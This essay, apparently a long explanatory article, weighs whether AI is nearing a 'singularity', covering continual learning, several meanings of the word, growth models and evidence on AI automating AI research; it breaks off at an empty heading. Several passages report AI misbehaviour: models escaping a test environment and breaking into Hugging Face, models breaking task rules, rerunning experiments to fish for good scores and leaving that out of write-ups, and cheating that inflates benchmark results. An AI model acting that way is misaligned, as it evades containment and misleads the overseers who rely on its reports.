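University of Sydney researchers Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter stated in July 2026 that today's language models do not learn while running. Their article, *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), responded to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, who had just said that we were in the singularity. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Riemer and Peter pointed out that the models were identical afterwards and concluded that they had learned nothing from what they did.

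Riemer and Peter are right about the weights, as far as public information goes, but "learned nothing" is too strong. A model that finds its way into an unfamiliar computer system has to discover things and use them in its next steps, as Astra did in its games. They also argue that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale, but the comparison that defines a general learner is narrower and easier to make.

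Some AI products do learn while people use them. Social media feeds, for example, adjust to what people watch. But these recommendation systems have a narrow job, so they have little bearing on whether a language model could learn a new profession.

Companies also have a reason to keep a model's weights fixed even if they could let them change. If each conversation changed a model, malicious users could teach it to behave badly. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk given in 2025 and 2026, raises the same difficulty for alignment, since many training methods are designed for a single model that doesn't change. The lack of a released model with changing weights is therefore only weak evidence about what a laboratory could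 build for its own use.

### Whether something is missing

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast some months later. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had gone further on the podcast in September, saying he expected systems that learn continually from their own experience to replace language models. He argued that language models learn to predict what people would say, while animals learn from what happens after they act.

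The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this gets the problem wrong. He thinks that if developers just keep scaling up their systems, the result will be indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. That could be true even if Sutton is right about learning.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 have moved the evidence towards Lambert's view. Language models scored below 1% in March, but similar systems had nearly perfect scores nine months later, and much of the gain came from better handling of context. This weakens the case that the early scores showed language models lacked some basic ingredient of learning. Robotics results also support Lambert. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, and beat most systems built for the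 purpose, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the improvement extends to physical robots and to tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do.

These results don't answer Patel's saxophone objection, which is about skills that take long practice and that no one can write down. The most relevant test would be to give a model one job for several months and measure whether it improved as much as a new employee. If it did so using only notes and a long context, it would hardly matter that its weights were fixed.

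The laboratories' own forecasts were more optimistic, but they are hard to score. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems", but he gave no date. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, and that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. The robotics prediction has held up fairly well, at least in simulation. Whether the continual learning prediction has come true depends on what counts as a satisfying solution. If that means a released model whose weights absorb new skills as it works, the prediction had not visibly come true by early December. Douglas has a better case if notes and compaction count, though the strongest evidence so far comes from games that last ten minutes.

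## What would count as a singularity

Suppose a future model improves at one job over several months as much as a new employee would. Whether that would be a singularity, or would lead to one, depends on what the word means. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including progress that keeps accelerating and the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down.

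Four meanings of "singularity" matter most for the argument from general learning: a point past which prediction fails, the moment when machines surpass people, an intelligence explosion, and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Writers often conflate them. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), because the boldest claims about the singularity contradict each other. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to describe the world of 2099 can't consistently believe that superhuman minds will make the future unpredictable, or that they will push progress far above the trend.

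### A point past which prediction fails

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point where "our old models must be discarded". Vinge thought science fiction writers had felt it first. They had once been able to set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained his choice of word by comparing it to its use in mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and Vinge added that nothing has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less predictable than what came before.

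Unpredictability is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of Vinge's view with chess, where you would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move. But a spectator who barely knew the rules could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur. We might similarly foresee some of what a superhuman AI would achieve without knowing how it would do it, if we knew its goals. Prediction would then fail for some questions years before it failed for others. Vinge also allowed for a gradual transition, which he called a soft takeoff. It would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might be over in less than 100 hours.

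A general learner would not necessarily bring about this kind of singularity. An AI that learns a job about as fast as a person need not be much harder to predict than a talented new colleague. It might become harder to predict by improving itself, but faster hardware alone might not be enough. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life.

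A singularity could also happen without any mind being cleverer than a person. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) considered what would happen if machines made the scientific community a hundred times larger. He asked readers to imagine the previous century's advances, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, all arriving in a single year. Most forecasts would be useless in such a year. So Vinge's singularity is likely if general learners are cheap enough to run in large numbers and science speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers.

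### The moment machines surpass people

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, described the singularity as the "alleged moment" when artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the word popular, predicts something different, though people often attribute this idea to him. He expects AI to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029, and the singularity to happen in 2045. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was sticking with 2045, although AI would probably pass the test before 2029.

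According to the publisher's summary of his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and vastly exceed it during the 2030s. He places the singularity later, when people can connect their brains directly to AI and make themselves a million times more intelligent. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his 2005 book ruled out the early 2030s because events would not yet have expanded "our intelligence" profoundly enough. He chose the mid-2040s because the computing capacity produced each year would then be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. The choice of a billion, rather than a million or a trillion, looks arbitrary. Kurzweil also sometimes sounds like Vinge, as when he describes 2045 in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* as the point where we no longer control AI and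 can't imagine what will happen.

Machines overtaking people would not by itself be evidence of an explosion, because it could happen without any acceleration, in what Sandberg calls a linear takeover. If human ability stays at 100 on some scale, and machines start at 40 and gain 5 points a year, they draw level in year 12 and are ahead in year 13 without ever improving faster. The change might still feel sudden, because people are more sensitive to differences in ability near the human level than to differences between two very weak machines, so they may barely notice the first ten years.

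A general learner is defined as matching people, not surpassing them, in how much experience it needs to learn a task. Whether AI surpasses people also depends on which tasks are compared, and on most lists of tasks, different abilities pass the human level at different times. Current models compare better with people at puzzle games than at reading signs.

A general learner would nevertheless probably surpass people at most intellectual work before long. Its owner could keep it learning day and night, and Solomonoff pointed out that the first very intelligent machine is expensive to train but the next is cheap, because the first one's memory can be copied. General learning alone wouldn't bring about Kurzweil's singularity, which requires a working link between brains and computers. Such a link would also make people harder to surpass.

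### An intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, takes Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines, to be the core meaning of the word. He defines three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

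Chalmers argues that AI will exist, that AI+ will follow soon afterwards, and that AI++ will follow soon after that, unless defeaters intervene. These include disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, and deliberate prevention. By "soon" he means within decades, which he considers conservative. An explosion that took forty years would therefore count as a singularity for him, though most people who use the word expect a faster one.

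A general learner is roughly at the first of these levels, at least in its ability to learn, while Good's argument starts from the second. An intelligence explosion is therefore at most a consequence of having a general learner, not part of the definition of one. Whether it is likely depends mainly on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which is an empirical question.

Chalmers also separates an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which AIs design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. Either could happen without the other, since the AIs could double in speed every generation without getting more intelligent, or get more intelligent while working at the same speed.

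Whether intelligence is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate in Elo points. A 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its progress is steady in Elo points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 every year. Anyone who reports that AI progress is accelerating therefore has to say by what measure, and why that measure is better than its logarithm. Growth to infinity doesn't have this problem, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

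### Growth that reaches infinity

The strictest meaning comes from mathematics. Let *A* be some measure of an AI's ability, and suppose that the AI works on improving itself, so that how fast *A* grows depends on how large it already is. Economists often write this as

rate of growth of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The number *k* sets the overall pace, and *r* sets how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If *r* is negative, progress slows as *A* rises. If *r* is 0, there is no feedback, and *A* rises at a constant rate. If *r* is between 0 and 1, progress speeds up, but each doubling of *A* takes longer than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date.

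The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1.

| Time | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

For *r* = 2, the solution at time *t* is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*). *A* takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. *A* also becomes infinite in a finite time if *r* is only slightly above 1, but it takes longer. With *r* = 1.1, it takes 10 units of time.

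Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, and that this formula suggests otherwise only because of its particular form. The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of growth at that point. There is a singularity exactly when these times add up to a finite total as *A* goes to infinity. If the rate is *A*², the total is 1. If the rate is *A* × log *A*, the total is infinite, so *A* never reaches infinity. Starting from about 2.7, it still grows to 15 at time 1, about 1,600 at time 2 and more than 500 million at time 3.

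Ord thinks a rate like *A* × log *A* is plausible if, for example, *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows. Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, also preferred this kind of formula, because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He therefore doubts that there will be a singularity in the mathematical sense.

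Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in a literal infinity. Sandberg points out that a formula with an infinity in it can still be useful. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity both contain singularities, which mark where the theories stop applying. Human population is a closer comparison. Several researchers found that its history fitted a curve of the form *C*/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at date *T*. The fit broke down around 1970, long before *T*, and one proposed explanation is that there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce.

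A similar curve might fit AI progress well for several years and then stop fitting. Genewein and colleagues expect something like this, because growth in finite systems usually slows well before the point where the curve would reach infinity, and ends up S-shaped. They also note that people now use "singularity" for any very rapid AI takeoff, whether or not the mathematics contains an infinity.

### Steps that take time

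The formula also assumes that improvement is continuous, so that a slightly better AI immediately contributes slightly more. In reality, a person or an AI has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease, and argues that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

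To see why, take the case *r* = 2 again, but make the improvement in steps of fixed length. At each step, *A* grows by *A*². Starting from 1, it goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806

and so on. If each step takes a year, *A* is 1,806 after four years, whereas the continuous version would have reached infinity after one. The stepped version never does. Only finitely many steps have happened by any given date, and each one adds a finite amount. No formula, however steep, can get round this while the steps have a fixed length, or even a minimum length.

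This is not very reassuring. After nine steps *A* would be more than 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If progress followed this rule for nine years, it would make no practical difference that *A* was still finite. But the example does show that larger and larger improvements can't produce a mathematical singularity unless the steps also get shorter.

Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions. When an AI improves in steps, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

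- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in *A* add up to infinity.

Generation times must shrink quickly enough that their total is finite. Steps lasting 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, because the third and fourth together last more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on.

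Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines an AI whose *n*th step takes 1/*n* and multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. Despite these enormous gains, it has no singularity. A second AI's *n*th step is only slightly quicker, taking 1/*n*^1.01, and its gains shrink as 1/*n*, but it reaches infinity at about time 100.6.

Solomonoff's 1985 paper contains the best-known case in which both conditions hold. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers take over the job of making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third takes 0.5, and so on. The total is

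2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. Chalmers adds intelligence to the same series. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence goes to infinity in year 4 as well, because there are infinitely many generations for the 10% gains to compound over.

Solomonoff's own model assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years at first, and every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The time it took to reach infinity also depended on the annual budget. If that budget could buy, at the starting price, a machine equal to the whole human computer science community, the model reached infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so spending a hundred times less made the wait less than five times as long.

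He estimated that hardware might be cheap enough to start this process in 2025. On a budget of $10 million a year, it would then reach the infinite point around 2036. He didn't expect it to get that far, and wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations are breaking down. But he thought a hundredfold increase over those 11 years was very likely.

The series 2, 1, 0.5 soon becomes physically absurd. After ten doublings, the next generation of computers has to be ready in about 17 hours. Some improvement loops are much shorter than that. Ord says AI systems can redesign the software around a model in seconds, whereas improving pretraining takes months and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise finds the shortest delays in software and the longest in building chip factories. But the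 very short loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

General learning doesn't remove this obstacle. However quickly an AI picks up new skills, building and testing its successor takes some minimum time, and even a one-second minimum rules out singular growth. This is the only one of the four kinds of singularity that a general learner would almost certainly not bring about.

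### An explosion without infinity

A minimum generation time would change the shape of an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Suppose that no generation in Solomonoff's series can take less than a month. The first five doublings take a little under four years and make the computers 32 times as fast. Every later doubling takes a month, so speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year.

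Ord thinks a real explosion could go through similar phases. While people do all the research, AI improves at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the rate of growth climbs. During this phase, a formula that reaches infinity in finite time might fit the data very well. When generation times can't fall any further, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate. Eventually ability levels off near a ceiling. The second exponential phase depends on each generation being better than the last by about the same percentage, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't prove.

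An intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence. It could stop because silicon chips or neural networks couldn't be improved any further, even if some other technology could do much better. It could also stop because nobody had training data for certain skills, leaving the AI brilliant at some things and poor at others. Two explosions that started from different systems might therefore end at different levels.

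None of this requires singular growth, so Good could be right about the intelligence explosion even though the mathematical singularity is probably impossible. Some of the dangers don't even require acceleration. If AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before, and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each development.

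It would be hard to tell during an explosion how far it would go. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continued, ability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it would still be finite in every later month. Many economic models would nonetheless treat the first three months as the start of a climb to infinity. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, because how far and how fast these can fall is better evidence than growth rates alone.

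Some measures can also go to infinity harmlessly. One is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. An AI that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in 10 tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. If it becomes perfectly reliable, the average becomes infinite and its graph would look just like a singularity, even though the AI would have become perfect at only one kind of task, possibly a very simple one. Over the same period, a graph of the percentage of correct answers would rise gently and level off at 100.

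Ord gives the same warning about one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete about half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon could reliably finish computer tasks of any length, provided they were of the kind METR tests. But it might still be unable to retain what it learned from one job to the next, or it might need far more practice than a person to learn an unfamiliar job. In the second case it wouldn't even be a general learner.

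## From general learning to an intelligence explosion

Suppose a laboratory has built a general learner. Four more things have to be true before an intelligence explosion follows:

1. The general learner can learn to do AI research.
2. The laboratory can copy it cheaply and run the copies fast.
3. Their research produces better AI.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.

The first three premises together imply faster progress. Progress keeps getting faster only if the fourth also holds, and most of the serious disagreement is about that premise.

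### Learning the job

The first premise seems to follow from the definition of a general learner, since people can learn to do AI research. But people vary greatly in how well they learn it, and most who study machine learning never invent a method that anyone else uses. An AI that learned the job as well as a typical graduate student would add to the supply of researchers without being better than the best of them.

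AI research also involves many different kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. Choosing what to investigate takes different skills from building a dataset or monitoring a training run, and an AI might learn some of these skills years before others.

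Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* raised a deeper objection: no brain is intelligent on its own. He argued that what people can achieve depends on their surroundings, and that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the individual brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, no individual has ever designed a mind better than their own. If anything can do that, he argued, it is a whole civilization working over generations, so a single very intelligent machine would not get far either.

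This is a good argument against a machine that improves itself in isolation. It is weaker against a general learner at an AI company, which would start with the published literature, the company's code and computers, and a large human staff. There would also be many copies of the learner.

### Copies of a researcher

Since a trained model is easy to copy, a laboratory that has one competent AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. Ord explains that in recent economic models, the amount of AI labour is the computing power available for research multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. If better algorithms halve the computing power each copy needs, the same machines can run twice as many copies.

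The best objection to counting copies as researchers is that they make each other less productive. Two teams may unknowingly run the same experiment, and large groups spend time coordinating. Economists represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ (lambda) that is at most 1. If λ is 1, a hundred copies do a hundred times as much as one, but if λ is 0.5, they do only ten times as much. Copies of a single model might have an unusually low λ, since they would tend to think of the same ideas, though they could also share results more quickly than people do.

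Companies already run weaker systems this way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The copies aren't free, but OpenAI's researchers evidently find them useful. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

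### How good AI is at AI research

No general learner exists to test, so the evidence on the third premise comes from current models. In October 2026 Epoch AI published an unusually direct test of whether these models can invent something. Epoch picked SDPO, a recent technique the models had never seen, in which a model trains on the lessons of its own earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, with no internet access, and asked each to invent a new training method that beat a strong existing one.

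Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO, the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method slowed training, and part of its score came from breaking the task's rules. Counting only the legitimate part and comparing at equal running time, the figure was 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

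The models also made their results look better than they were. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns. An AI's research is much less useful if people have to check every result it reports.

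Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper but still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments. This suggests that having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

A single task can't settle whether AI can do research, and this one set a high standard. SDPO is a published success, while most new methods people try fail. We also don't know how a typical researcher would have done with the same task and budget. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar pattern from a different design. In that study, agents were given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the researchers who wrote that paper graded the results. In both cases the agents did all the engineering without help, but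 the graders rejected the research.

AI does better on the ordinary work of a lab. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the rise could come from picking more suitable ones.

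The same report examined where the main ideas behind recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the core ideas. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that AI had begun to contribute ideas as well as carry them out.

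METR's time horizons cover a longer period. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) lists them as about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. If that continued, within ten months models would be able to do tasks that take a person a full working month, about 170 hours.

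The individual figures are very uncertain. METR's range for the 12-hour model ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where it would fail (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cheating can add to the uncertainty. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

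The tasks are also well defined and easy to check, and a lot of research is neither. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. An AI system sped up a piece of code used in AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy was like that of the best people, but better executed. Muon, a new algorithm for training neural networks that came from human research, was a deeper contribution. It cut the training time of a small language model by 21% in a public speed contest. The percentages are similar, but a new training algorithm can help with many models, whereas a faster piece of code helps only the programs that use it.

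So the third premise is partly true already. When AI does AI research, it produces some better AI, mostly by making known methods work faster. Ord notes that this isn't quite what Good had in mind. Many recent models of an intelligence explosion are models of an efficiency explosion, in which AI of a fixed ability gets cheaper and its copies multiply. Ord regards them as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, but nobody has modelled that well.

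### Whether the next gain is as easy as the last

Chalmers supports the fourth premise with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. An AI that is 10% better than its predecessor can then design a successor at least 10% better than itself, and the gains compound. If the thesis is false, the total improvement may be small. For example, if each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), no generation will be more than about 21% better than the original.

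Riley Harris, in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the evidence Chalmers offers for the thesis. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, and this small difference let him design the computer, while the average person designed hardly anything of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* because the example shows at most that the thesis held at one point on the scale, and an explosion needs it to hold at every point along the way. He also objects that the example treats intelligence and the ability to design as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, and they didn't design the computer.

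Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the first fish are easy to catch and later ones take days. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips are his most relevant case, since their capacity doubled about every two years for decades. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doublings continued only because the industry spent far more on research.

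An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity does not necessarily rule out an explosion. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21.5 doublings from 1971 to 2014. If the fall was spread evenly over them, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before. If AIs did all the research and ran on the chips they designed, each doubling would double the number of researchers, when the next would need only 14% more. Unless the extra researchers were nearly useless, the doublings would come faster and faster, even as ideas kept getting harder to find.

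The chip example assumes that researchers are the only thing in short supply. A chip designer also needs factories and test equipment, and doubling the number of designers doesn't double those. Thorstad lists such bottlenecks as a separate reason for doubt, and Chollet made much the same point in his 2017 essay, where he argued that when one part of a system improves itself, another part ends up holding it back. A reader who commented on Harris's summary replied that the inputs to AI can often replace each other. A laboratory that runs short of data can look for algorithms that need less, or use computing power to generate more. Only some shortages can be solved this way, and we can't tell from the general argument which ones will matter.

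Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. This is a fair objection to anyone who equates intelligence with hardware. But a gain that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. For example, a linear gain in chess rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Whether an explosion happens depends on how much each gain helps with the next round of research.

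Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion need strong evidence, because they are predicting extraordinary growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't claim to show that an explosion is impossible. Doubling intelligence every two years would multiply it by a thousand in twenty years, which he considers too slow. An acceleration could stop far short of the level he describes and still be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here.

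### The returns condition

Economists have put the dispute about the fourth premise in terms that laboratories could measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power. They then identify two ways a gain in efficiency affects the pace of further gains.

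The first effect is direct. Better algorithms might make the next discovery easier, because there is more to build on, or harder, because someone has already made the easy discoveries. The second goes through AI itself: better algorithms make more able AI, and more able AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. AI progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps accelerating without any more people or computing power, if

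direct effect + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The threshold is 1 because growth is proportional. When efficiency is 1% higher, each month's improvement has to be 1% bigger to keep the growth rate the same.

As an invented example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, so a 1% gain in efficiency alone raises the pace of improvement by 0.4%, and suppose the same gain raises AI ability by 0.8%. If a 1% gain in ability speeds up research by 0.5%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows. If it speeds up research by 0.9%, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and growth accelerates. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes in the two cases if the first takes a year.

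| Doubling | Total 0.8 | Total 1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 11.0 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 8.6 months |
| Eleventh | 48 months | 5.2 months |

For the first couple of years, it would be hard to tell the two apart.

In the formula, Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find means that the direct effect is below 1, but this doesn't rule out an explosion. The direct effect is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. If it is 0.4, there is still an explosion if the loop through AI adds more than 0.6. Ord's copies are a special case of this. If AI does all the research and each 1% gain in efficiency allows 1% more copies, the loop adds λ, the exponent that accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. With a direct effect of 0.4, a λ of 0.7 would then be enough for an explosion, but 0.5 would be too low.

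These elasticities can change, so a loop can be strong for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of building a model than with others, causing growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to zero, training still needs half as much computing power as before, so efficiency can at most double. Some components also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already achieves 50% of a chip's maximum performance can at most become twice as fast.

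### Putting real numbers in

To compare the condition with the real world, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and computing power that go into research. This suggests that research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. To meet the condition, the 4.5 points therefore have to make research about twice as productive, or roughly 15% more productive for each point.

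The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated the speedup at about four times. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. A gain of 15% a point would have required a speedup of more than nine times.

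Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Research also uses more than labour, so making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive. But an average can hide a rise. An improvement that does nothing for AI research in a chatbot that can barely write code may do a lot in a good coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

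The threshold is as uncertain as the observation. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year when they cover the whole process of building a model. With the tenfold figure, and all else equal, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the observed 9%. If research inputs have been growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Inputs may well have grown faster lately. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The gap between the 15% needed and the 9% observed is therefore weak evidence that progress was not yet self-sustaining. The comparison is more useful for showing what the laboratories would have to measure.

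### Anthropic's speedup

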